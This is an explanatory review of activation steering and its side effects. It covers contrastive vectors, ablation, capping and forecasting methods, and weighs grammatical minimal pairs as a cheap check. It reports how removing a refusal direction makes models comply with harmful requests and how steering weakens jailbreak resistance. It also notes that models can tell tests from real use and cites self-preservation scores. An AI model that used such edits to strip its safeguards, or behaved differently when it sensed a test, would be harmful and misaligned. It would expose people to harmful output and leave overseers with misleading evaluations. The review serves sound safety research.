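# Measuring the Side Effects of Activation Steering with Grammatical Minimal Pairs

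## What are activation steering and grammatical minimal pairs?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes internally while it runs. It needs no retraining and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so removing the edit restores the original model. Researchers have used steering to make chatbots agree less readily with their users, to adjust which requests they refuse, and to check whether the results of safety tests can be trusted. The edit usually changes other behaviours as well as the intended one. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that unintended changes were common.

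A grammatical minimal pair, a concept from linguistics, is two sentences that differ in one controlled point, which makes one grammatical and the other not. Researchers use large sets of these pairs to test which grammatical distinctions a language model is sensitive to. The pairs might also serve as a quick check on steering, since an edit meant to reduce flattery should not affect verb agreement.

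### From tokens to predictions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The cats", for instance, a model might give "annoy" a probability of 1% and "annoys" 0.1%. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. To score an existing sentence, the program multiplies the probabilities the model gives to each token based on the tokens before it.

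Between input and prediction lies a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for interpreting and editing models, set out the usual design. The model starts by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks compute something from the current vector and add the result to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

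x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The running vector x is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is called an activation. The model turns the activation after the last layer into next-token probabilities.

Each block adds its output to the stream, so an activation is the sum of contributions from everything earlier in the network. Steering works by adding one more vector to that sum, which changes the input to every later layer. This is also a reason to expect spillover, since the same activation represents both the tone of a reply and the fact that "cats" is plural.

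### How to build a steering vector

Most steering work assumes that a model represents a high-level concept, such as refusal, as a direction in activation space. The standard way to find that direction is to collect activations with and without the behaviour, average each group, and subtract one mean from the other.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "(A) Yes, I consent" and "(B) No, I don't consent" as the options. Each question goes through the model twice, once followed by the letter that matches the behaviour under study and once by the other letter. With a(p, c) for the activation at the answer letter c after the prompt p, and N for the number of questions, the steering vector is

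v = (1/N) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

Both runs use the same question, so the subtraction cancels most of its content. Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces the remaining noise. The computation took less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations with flattering answers are (5, 4) and (3, 6), and those with honest answers are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and their difference is (3, 4). That vector has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8).

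A steering vector can also be computed without paired answers. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) obtained a refusal vector by subtracting the mean activation on 128 harmless requests from the mean on 128 harmful ones. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models play characters from a list of 275 roles, then subtracted the average activation during role-play from the activation when the model answers as itself.

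### Three ways to edit an activation

For a unit vector v, the dot product h·v is the projection of an activation h onto v, or how far h extends in that direction. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) interprets this number as the degree to which the behaviour is present in the activation. All three common edits change the projection and leave the rest of h, which is perpendicular to v, unchanged. The table applies each edit to two activations, (2, 1) with projection 2 and (3.8, 3.4) with projection 5, using the v from the example above.

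| Edit | Formula | Applied to (2, 1) | Applied to (3.8, 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, with α = −3 | h' = h + αv | (2, 1) − 3(0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −1.4); projection −1 | (2, 1); projection 2 |
| Removal | h' = h − (h·v)v | (2, 1) − 2(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6); projection 0 | (0.8, −0.6); projection 0 |
| Limiting, with a floor of τ = 3 | h' = h − min(h·v − τ, 0)v | (2, 1) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8); projection 3 | unchanged; projection 5 |

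Adding a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of how strongly the behaviour was already present. The coefficient α sets the steering strength, and its sign determines whether the behaviour increases or decreases. Raw coefficients can't be compared directly across models. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used 2000 for Gemma 2 27B and 200 for Qwen 3 32B, because activations at the chosen layer of Qwen are smaller. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) makes strengths easier to compare by first scaling the vector to the average size of an activation at that layer, so a strength of 1 adds a vector about as large as the activation itself. Steering strength has a practical limit whatever the units. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, and Qwen, when steered too strongly toward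 a "Pacifist" role, produced little except repetitions of "the truth that is the truth".

Removal, or directional ablation, sets the projection onto v to zero. The two activations in the table differed only along v, so removal makes them identical, and later layers can no longer use the difference. Wang and colleagues apply this edit at every layer and every token, presumably because later blocks could otherwise write the direction back in, whereas addition needs only a single layer.

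Setting the projection to zero is arbitrary, though. In the toy example, the honest answers have a mean of (1, 1), whose projection on v is 1.4, so removal pushes an activation past the honest average. Marshall and colleagues argue that this matters in practice. When they removed the refusal direction from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model, it produced strings of digits and word fragments. When they instead set the projection to its average for non-refusing examples, the model produced coherent text.

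Limiting the projection changes an activation only when its projection falls outside a chosen range. Lu and colleagues call their version activation capping. Their v is the direction from role-played characters to the model's default assistant persona, and the floor τ stops the model from drifting too far from that persona. They set τ to the 25th percentile of projections across 912,000 responses, and had to apply the cap at several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). Replacing min with max in the formula turns the floor into a ceiling. This edit should have the mildest side effects of the three, since it leaves activations already in range unchanged, but that expectation needs testing.

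### What makes steering safety-motivated

Steering counts as safety-motivated when its purpose is to make a model less harmful or more honest, or to make a test of the model more trustworthy. The same formulas can also be used to make a model less safe. Wang and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction from Llama 2 7B Chat raised its compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 93%.

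Sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not they are right, is a common target of steering. Llama 2 called a plan to eat only dessert a great idea when the sycophancy vector was added, and recommended a balanced diet when it was subtracted. Kelkar and colleagues used ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen. The usual complaint about refusal is that models turn down safe requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and Wang and colleagues steer to reduce this. Persona-based jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards by assigning it a character. Lu and colleagues used capping to cut harmful responses to them by nearly 60%.

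Steering can also be used in safety audits. Safety tests are informative only if models behave in them as they would in real use, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that frontier models can often tell tests from real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives this ability, called evaluation awareness, its own section in the alignment assessment. Auditors can look for the direction that encodes "this is a test" and suppress it during the test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that doing so in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B left the model's self-preservation score nearly unchanged, which is some evidence that awareness of the test had not distorted the score. Amplifying the direction lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%.

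This kind of audit relies on the steering vector having only its intended effect. If the vector also makes the model reason less clearly, the auditor ends up measuring the model in that impaired state.

### Efficacy, specificity and side effects

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, judge a steering method on two properties. Efficacy is how far it changes the behaviour it is meant to change. Specificity is how far it leaves everything else unchanged, which they measure as the score of the steered model minus the score of the unsteered one on some other task. (They go on to distinguish general, control and robust specificity, according to what has to stay the same.)

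Wang and colleagues' work on false refusal shows that an intervention can have high efficacy but low specificity. They built a vector from safe requests that sound dangerous and removed it from Llama 2 7B Chat. Compliance on a test set of such requests rose from 14.8% to 100%, but compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 2.3% to 46.1%. They then applied the removal formula to the vector itself to take out the part that overlapped with true refusal. Removing this revised vector from the model was much less effective but restored most of the specificity, with compliance at 65.6% on the safe requests and 3.1% on the harmful ones.

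A side effect is any change that steering causes in a behaviour or ability other than its target. Side effects can be helpful or harmful. For example, some of Lu and colleagues' capping settings slightly improved benchmark scores. Harmful side effects are called "collateral damage".

### Minimal pairs as a possible check

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) introduces the minimal pair with "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Both sentences open with "The cats", so the model's probabilities are the same up to that point, and the difference comes mostly from the verb. If "annoy" gets 0.010 and "annoys" 0.001, and "Tim" is equally likely after either, the grammatical sentence is ten times as probable and the model passes. The contrast pairs used to build a steering vector rely on similar reasoning,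 since the two texts differ at only one point and any difference in the results can be attributed to it.

Suppose steering moves the two probabilities to 0.006 and 0.003. The model still passes, but only by two to one. In principle, a pair can therefore reveal a disturbance well before the model makes a mistake.

Minimal pairs also take less compute to evaluate than generated responses. To map side effects, Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 generated responses per model, and a second language model had to score each one on all 67 behaviours. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, or 134,000 short sentences. Each sentence takes a single pass through the model, whereas a generated response takes one pass per token, and the results don't need a judge. Unintended changes are also easier to identify. Someone could defend a change in how often a model refuses requests as part of a sycophancy vector's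 aim, but a change in subject-verb agreement is hard to defend that way.

Steering may leave a model's grammar intact even when it has harmful side effects elsewhere. Goyal and Daumé found that steering against excessive refusal preserved general abilities and the refusal of plainly harmful requests, but made models considerably easier to jailbreak. It is not clear why grammatical minimal pairs would detect that change.

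To test directly whether minimal pairs can reveal a steering vector's unintended damage with little compute, researchers would run a full grammar suite, a large collection of pairs sorted by grammatical phenomenon, on a model steered with various safety vectors. They would then compare the results with those for random vectors of the same size. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, so the available evidence is indirect. It comes from research on what steering disrupts and from studies that used minimal pairs to test models changed in other ways.

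## What else changes when one behaviour is steered?

Researchers usually check a steered model on a few other abilities that they picked beforehand, so they miss side effects on anything else. Ong and colleagues instead steered 67 behaviours one at a time and scored every response on all 67. They arranged the results in a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each cell shows how steering the row's behaviour affected the column's.

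### How the cross-effect matrix works

The 67 behaviours range from asking clarifying questions and using analogies to documenting code, showing empathy and refusing risky requests. Ong and colleagues computed a steering vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, using the difference of means, and added it to every token at a single middle layer. They used three open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where B stands for billions of parameters. The matrix has a row only for each vector that reliably moved its own behaviour in the intended direction, which gives 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. The other behaviours still have columns, because a judge can score a behaviour even without a vector that reliably steers it.

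A model has little opportunity to show empathy when asked to sort a list, so the study used varied prompts to give every behaviour a chance to appear. There were six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight."), coding problems, questions about a supplied document, messages from upset customers, creative writing tasks and borderline-harmful requests.

For each vector, the researchers looked for the widest range of steering strengths that left the text coherent, because it makes little sense to rate incoherent text for empathy. They allowed perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the unsteered model, to rise by at most 20%, and the text could not become too repetitive. They then took five evenly spaced strengths from that range, from negative to positive, and generated four responses to each prompt at each strength.

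A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, rated every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, if the judge gave 2 and 3 a probability of 50% each, the score is 2.5.

The last step turns these scores into one number per pair of behaviours. For each prompt, the researchers fit a straight line to the scores of its 20 responses. With s for the score of a response at strength α, and ᾱ for the mean strength, the slope of the line is

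β = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

The average of these slopes over the 96 prompts is M, the entry in the matrix. Vectors have different usable ranges, so to compare them the researchers multiply M by the width w of the range:

Δ = wM

In an invented example, the steered behaviour is conciseness and the measured one is initiative, meaning that the model makes suggestions nobody asked for. At strengths of −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04, the average initiative scores are 2.5, 2.3, 2.2, 2.2 and 2.0. The slope is −5.5 and the range is 0.08 wide, so Δ, the change from the strongest push against conciseness to the strongest push towards it, is −0.44. Steering from the unsteered model to either end of the range should produce roughly half that change.

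An effect counted as significant only if its average slope differed clearly from zero across prompts, after a correction for testing thousands of cells at once. (Random vectors hardly moved the scores.)

### How many behaviours move, and how far

| Model | Significant side effects | Median change in score | Share above half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,124 of 3,432 pairs (33%) | 0.20 | 7% |
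| Gemma 3 12B | 1,676 of 3,432 pairs (49%) | 0.25 | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1,562 of 3,102 pairs (50%) | 0.25 | 22% |

Steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others on average, depending on the model. Most of these changes are small. A change of 0.25 points is about 8% of the range of a 1-to-4 scale, and a reader would probably miss it in a single response. But the largest tenth exceed 0.75 points on the two bigger models. The lower count on Gemma 3 4B doesn't seem to result from less sensitive measurement, since the smallest detectable change was between 0.10 and 0.12 points on all three models.

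Some of the strongest effects are easy to predict. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92. Others are more surprising. A vector for explaining clearly why a request is being declined raised initiative by 1.09, and one for adding security defences to code raised it by 0.92. Ong and colleagues also checked how many of the significant effects came from pairs of behaviours that exclude each other more or less by definition. Such pairs made up 12% to 17%, about the same as their share of all pairs.

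The results held up well on different prompts. Two matrices built from separate halves of the prompts ranked the effects similarly, with correlations from 0.73 to 0.86, and the hundred largest effects almost always had the same sign in both. The matrix is less reliable for identifying which of the six kinds of prompt a side effect appears in. After the researchers subtracted each pair's average effect, the remaining differences between kinds of prompt reproduced poorly on Gemma 3 4B, with a correlation of 0.28. Using a straight line also simplifies the effects, though their departures from it were mild.

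The number of side effects depends on which behaviour is steered. On Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative moved 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent moved 9. The size of an effect depends more on which behaviour is measured. The measured behaviour alone accounts for 34% to 49% of the variation in effect size, compared with 5% to 15% for the steered behaviour alone. Some behaviours shift under almost any steering vector and others rarely do, so the result of checking a single behaviour depends partly on which kind it is.

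### Elaboration against terseness

One pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. Each steering vector has one number for how much it pushes the model to elaborate, and each measured behaviour has one number for how it responds to that push. The pattern's prediction for each cell is the product of the two numbers. Initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation in stages are at one end of the pattern, and minimal answers and punchy advertising copy are at the other.

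Ong and colleagues tested whether the pattern arises simply because judges give longer responses higher marks on everything. They removed the part of each score that response length predicts in unsteered text, and the pattern still accounted for 71% to 76% of the variance in the adjusted matrices. In unsteered responses, the largest shared pattern explained only about 9% to 10% of the variance, so the 67 scales are unlikely to be one scale under different names. Still, a vector's place on the pattern correlates at 0.93 or more with its effect on length. The most natural reading is that many vectors make the model write more or less, and that the judge's scores reflect what the extra text contains.

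Prompting a model for a style can cause the same trade-off without any edit to activations. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts for 12 style words that were common in 127 papers on conversational agents, using GPT-5 mini, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3 8B. A judge model compared each styled response with a neutral one and picked the one that showed a given trait more strongly, so a win rate of 50% means no effect. Responses to prompts asking for concision won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Asking for efficiency also shortened the responses, but the win rates fell less, to 37.8% and 33.8%.

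Ong and colleagues cite this finding as an example of what steering does, but it comes from prompts, so I think it is more useful as a comparison.

If asking a model to be brief is enough to make it seem less expert, then part of the effect in the matrix probably comes from how these traits go together in writing. Any method that made the model brief would then produce that part too. The drop in apparent expertise is still a side effect, but it is weak evidence that the edit damaged the model.

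Cho and colleagues used activation steering only to restore a trait that had weakened when they prompted for another. When they prompted Llama 3 to be concise and added a vector for expertise, its win rate on expertise rose from 28% to 66%, but its win rate on concision fell from 81% to 37%. Some pairs of traits conflicted less. For example, adding an empathy vector to a model prompted to be curious raised its scores for both. In a revised version of the study with six open models, steering lowered the prompted trait by 21.9 percentage points on average and restored 19.2 points of the weakened one. Rewording the prompt to mention both traits lowered the prompted trait less and restored more of the other.

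The elaboration pattern explains only part of the effects in the matrix. For 43% to 50% of the significant effects, most of the effect lies outside the pattern, and at least 80% of significant effects keep their sign when the pattern is removed. On the Gemma models, safety behaviours respond little to the pattern, so most of the changes in them have some other source. On Qwen, however, how strictly the model refuses is among the behaviours that respond more strongly, so a vector that merely makes Qwen wordier may also change what it refuses.

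### Effects that reverse

The effect of steering one behaviour on another often differs from the reverse effect, so measuring one doesn't reliably reveal the other. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, Ong and colleagues found that the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. On Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough.

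These reversals are unlikely to be due to chance. A stricter test, which required both effects in a pair to hold up together, confirmed all 39 reversals on Gemma 3 4B, 89 of the 90 it could check on Gemma 3 12B, and 46 of 53 on Qwen. The reversals are one reason the similarity between two steering vectors, which is the same in both directions, predicts side effects poorly. The researchers predicted the sign of an effect more successfully from the unsteered model's activations.

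### Side effects on safety tests

Most of the 67 behaviours concern style and helpfulness. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark around safety instead, with 18 datasets in nine areas. They steered in five of the areas:

- refusal of harmful requests, which they suppressed
- hallucinations that contradict a supplied text
- hallucinations that assert unsupported facts
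- stereotyped answers about demographic groups
- agreement with toxic statements about such groups

They measured the other four areas without steering them. These are reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviour, which covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations.

Siu and colleagues steered hallucination and bias to make models safer, but they steered refusal only to suppress it, which makes a model less safe. They left out the reverse intervention because, they say, adding the refusal vector makes models refuse everything. Their refusal results therefore describe the side effects of an attack.

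The benchmark compares five methods, which differ in how they find a direction and what they do with it:

| Method | How it finds the direction | How it edits activations |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference of means | Removes the direction at every layer |
| ACE | Difference of means | Sets the projection to its average for examples without the behaviour, at one layer |
| CAA | Difference of means on multiple-choice answers | Adds the vector at one layer, only to tokens after the instruction |
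| PCA | Direction along which the activations vary most | Adds the vector at one layer |
| LAT | Direction along which differences between random pairs of activations vary most | Adds vectors at several layers |

For each method, the researchers searched for the layer and strength that worked best, and by default threw out settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. They then computed two numbers. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, averaged over the datasets for the steered behaviour:

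effectiveness = mean of (steered − unsteered) / (1 − unsteered)

Entanglement is the typical size of the change on all the other datasets, whichever way it goes:

entanglement = √ mean of (steered − unsteered)²

If steering raises a score from 60% to 80%, it achieves half of the possible improvement, so effectiveness is 0.5. If it also raises one unrelated score by 3% and lowers another by 4%, entanglement is about 3.5%.

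On Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, no matter which behaviour the researchers steered. Entanglement in these areas exceeded 10% on Llama and was around 5% on the other two models, while for reasoning it stayed below 2% in every case. In the most extreme cases, scores for social behaviour fell by 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered commonsense morality scores by 26%. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, with shifts ranging from 28% left to 25% right.

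Noise may inflate the average entanglement scores. Each social dataset has only about 110 prompts, so one changed verdict moves a score by almost 1%. The formula squares every change, so random flips add to entanglement instead of cancelling out. Noise cannot explain a drop of 76%, but it could make up part of an average of 5%. It affects the two main reasoning datasets less because they have 448 and 500 questions, so the true gap between social behaviour and reasoning may be somewhat narrower than it looks.

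No method came out best everywhere. ACE gave the most effectiveness per unit of entanglement when suppressing refusal, with ratios from 6.0 to 9.7 across the three models, whereas CAA never exceeded 0.9. For hallucination, PCA had the best ratio on Llama, at 1.8, but on Gemma its ratio was −0.8, meaning that it made hallucination worse. LAT failed to suppress refusal on Gemma and yet had the best ratio there for reducing bias. (That ratio flatters it a little, because no method achieved more than 20% of the possible improvement on bias, and a weak intervention has few side effects to divide by.)

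Two steering methods with the same aim can have different side effects on the same model. PCA and CAA both made Llama assert fewer unsupported facts, but PCA also made it contradict supplied texts less often, while CAA made it do so more often. Each steering vector therefore needs its own test, because finding no harmful side effects from one is weak evidence about another with the same purpose.

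Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which applies the edit only when a prompt's activations resemble those for the steered behaviour. This usually gave a better trade-off than steering every prompt. But when Llama was conditionally steered not to contradict supplied texts, it still complied with more harmful requests, agreed with more toxic statements and gave worse answers to moral questions.

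Steering a behaviour that has no obvious link to refusal can still change how often a model refuses. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary behaviour vectors to six open models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50, though the change was typically under 15 points when the requests were plainly worded. Some vectors also changed how often the models refused harmless requests.

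### Common findings and limits

All of this work suggests that steering normally has side effects, and that some behaviours change much more easily than others. Steering readily changes how a model treats its users but hardly affects its accuracy on exam questions. Similarly, Goyal and Daumé found that steering preserved general abilities but weakened resistance to jailbreaks.

None of these studies tested grammar, so they don't show whether it is as stable as reasoning. The reasoning tests also scored only whether the final answer was right, so they would not detect the smaller shifts in preference that minimal pairs can reveal. The filter for coherent text is the closest thing to a language check in the cross-effect matrix. Nearly all the side effects in the matrix occurred at steering strengths that passed this filter, so fluent output does not guarantee that other behaviours are unchanged.

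The steered models are small by current standards. Those in the cross-effect matrix have at most 12 billion parameters and those in *SteeringSafety* at most 8 billion, while Li and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion. There is little reason to assume that side effects are smaller in larger models. Li and colleagues found larger changes in refusal on the bigger Qwen models when prompts were adversarial, and Gemma 3 12B had more significant side effects than Gemma 3 4B. But Qwen 2.5 7B had about as many as Gemma 3 12B, so size is not the only factor. Siu and colleagues also required immediate answers of at most 64 tokens, so their results may not carry over to models that reason at length before answering.

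The other shared weakness is the reliance on judge models. When Ong and colleagues gave the same responses to two judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.93. One of the researchers also rated 20 responses for each of 15 behaviours, correcting ratings drafted by a language model without seeing the judge's scores. The correlations between these ratings and the judge's scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviours reached the team's threshold of 0.70: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for novices and use of analogies. For the other eleven, the main evidence for the judge's scores is that a second language model gave similar ones.

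*SteeringSafety* has this problem in only some areas. The largest changes were in social behaviours, and these results depend on GPT-4o's judgements. The moral and political shifts don't, because those tests record which option the tested model chose.

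## Why does an edit along one direction disturb other behaviours?

Steering disturbs another behaviour when the edit changes something that later layers use to produce that behaviour. The simplest cause is overlap. Suppose that later layers detect a feature, such as a formal tone, by taking the dot product of the activation with a unit vector f. Call the result the feature's reading. Adding a unit steering vector v at strength α changes the reading by

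α (f·v)

For unit vectors, f·v is the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is 0.3, adding 8v raises the reading by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. If it is −0.3, the reading falls by 2.4, and if the vectors are perpendicular, the reading doesn't change. Removing v changes the reading by −(h·v)(f·v), so the side effect varies from token to token with the projection h·v.

Some overlap between feature directions is hard to avoid. A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. If a feature's direction has a cosine of 0.05 with the edit direction, an edit of size 8 moves that feature by only 0.4, but it may move thousands of other features by similar amounts.

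An edit can affect even features perpendicular to it, because most models rescale each activation to a standard size before passing it to a block. If an activation has length 10, a perpendicular edit of size 8 increases its length to 12.8. Rescaling then shrinks the readings along all directions perpendicular to the edit by 22%. Some steering methods avoid this by restoring the original length after the edit.

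### Adding up the disturbance

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn overlap into a single measure. Let h be the activation before steering and x the activation after it, both scaled to length 1. Steering changes the reading of a feature f by f·(x − h). They square this change, so that rises and falls don't cancel, and average it over all features except the target:

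E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ = E[f fᵀ]

E is the average over features. Σ is a table of numbers, with a row and a column for each dimension of the activation, that shows which directions the features cluster in.

Suppose there are only two such features, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Then

Σ = [[0.82, 0.24], [0.24, 0.18]]

Shifting the activation by (1, 0) changes the two readings by 1 and 0.8, for an average squared change of 0.82. Shifting it by (0, 1) changes them by 0 and 0.6, for an average of 0.18. The shifts are equally long, but the first causes more than four times the average squared change. Length alone would be a reliable measure of an edit's side effects only if features pointed evenly in all directions, and in language models they tend to cluster.

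Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from activations. They run 100,000 tokens of web text through the model, scale each activation h to length 1 and average h hᵀ. Under this estimate, a shift disturbs other behaviours more if ordinary activations have large projections along its direction. They reason that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of features, so features that appear often or strongly contribute most to the average.

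This is a questionable choice for safety. Web text rarely calls for refusing a harmful request, so a direction that matters only for refusal may look cheap to disturb. (Nguyen and colleagues point out that users can choose another corpus to reflect their own priorities.)

The steering method COAST searches for the least damaging edit that achieves a required projection onto the steering vector. If the possible activations are points on a globe with the steering vector at the north pole, the required projection fixes a latitude. An existing method, Slerp, goes due north until it reaches that latitude, which is the best route if all directions are equally damaging. COAST starts where Slerp stops, then moves along the same latitude towards a point with less collateral damage. In the experiments, it took a single step.

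On Qwen 2.5 14B, the correlation between collateral damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. However, the data points came from two steering methods at many strengths. Stronger steering increases collateral damage and lowers accuracy, so the length of the edit alone might have correlated with accuracy almost as well.

Comparing COAST with Slerp is a better test of whether Σ matters, and the differences are small. Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to comply with harmful requests. Averaged over all strengths, the two methods' accuracy differed by at most 0.33 percentage points, and COAST was ahead on only two models. In grade-school maths, COAST scored higher on all four, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. Its advantage over simple addition was much larger, up to 20% in accuracy at the same rate of harmful compliance. Slerp also preserves the activation's length and, like COAST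 in this experiment, adapts the edit to each token, so these shared features probably explain most of the advantage over addition.

### Why overlap is not enough

If overlap were the main cause of side effects, the cosine between two steering vectors should predict how steering one behaviour affects the other. Ong and colleagues tested this on their cross-effect matrix. They fitted a straight line from cosine to measured effect, leaving out one behaviour at a time, and used the line to predict the effects involving the omitted behaviour. Cosine explained 6% of the variance on Gemma 3 4B, 1% on Gemma 3 12B and 19% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

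Even the best variant for each model, chosen after seeing the results, explained at most 23%. On the Gemma models the best variant was whitening, which gives less weight to directions in which ordinary activations vary a lot, whereas COAST gives them more. Whitening made the predictions worse on Qwen, so there is no obvious way to choose a variant without first measuring the side effects.

Cosine also can't account for pairs of behaviours with opposite effects on each other, since it is the same in either order. It leaves out two things. The direction that best induces a behaviour may differ from the one that best detects it, and the layers after the edit transform the edit before it affects the output. Ong and colleagues include both in their forecast:

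predicted effect of steering i on behaviour j = (W vᵢ)·rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering vector. The probe rⱼ is a direction fitted to predict the judge's score for behaviour j from activations four or five layers after the edit. The matrix W predicts those later activations from the activations at the edited layer. The researchers fitted W and the probes on 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses per model, so a forecast requires no steering.

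A small example shows how this produces effects with opposite signs. Let uncertainty be the direction a = (1, 0) and thoroughness the direction b = (0, 1), and use the same directions as probes. The two are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Let the later layers act as

W = [[1, 0.5], [−0.5, 1]]

The 1s on the diagonal represent the edit as the residual stream carries it forward unchanged. The other two numbers represent what the later blocks add in response to the edit.

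| Steering vector | After the later layers | Change in uncertainty | Change in thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0) | Wa = (1, −0.5) | +1 | −0.5 |
| b = (0, 1) | Wb = (0.5, 1) | +0.5 | +1 |

Ong and colleagues found that steering Gemma 3 4B towards uncertainty made it less thorough, while steering it towards thoroughness made it more uncertain. An edit of size 8 would produce a side effect of size 4 in either case, even though overlap predicts none.

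The next table shows the correlation between each method's ranking of a held-out steering vector's side effects and the measured ranking. It covers only behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The last row gives an estimate of how well the measurements would agree if repeated.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
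| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Repeated measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Including the later layers helps, but most of the ranking remains unexplained. The forecast is better at predicting signs. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine got 66% to 75% right on its own top tenth, and the difference from the forecast was too small to be statistically clear. So cosine predicts the whole pattern of side effects poorly, but its largest predictions still give useful information about sign.

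Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When the researchers replaced W with the actual change in activations after steering, the forecast improved only a little. When they fitted new probes to the measured side effects of other steering vectors, the correlation on Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.33 to 0.65. Apparently, a direction that detects thoroughness in ordinary text often predicts poorly how an edit changes thoroughness.

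The collateral damage measure also leaves out the later layers, since Σ describes activations only where the edit happens. In principle, replacing Σ with Wᵀ E[r rᵀ] W would count the changes after the edit has passed through those layers. It still wouldn't show whether each change is an increase or a decrease, because squaring removes the sign, so both side effects in the example would contribute 0.25.

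### Can the harmful part of a vector be removed?

If later layers turn only one part of a steering vector into a harmful side effect, removing that part might leave the rest useful. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) tried this with vectors that make models easier to jailbreak. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models towards corrigibility (accepting human correction), power-seeking and self-awareness.

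The CAST method learns one direction, removes it from the steering vector, and rescales the vector to its original length. An optimiser searches for a direction whose removal makes the steered model more likely to refuse harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. The removal must also keep the model's predictions on prompts about the target behaviour close to those under the original vector.

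The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the three behaviours and seven attack scenarios:

| Steering vector | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

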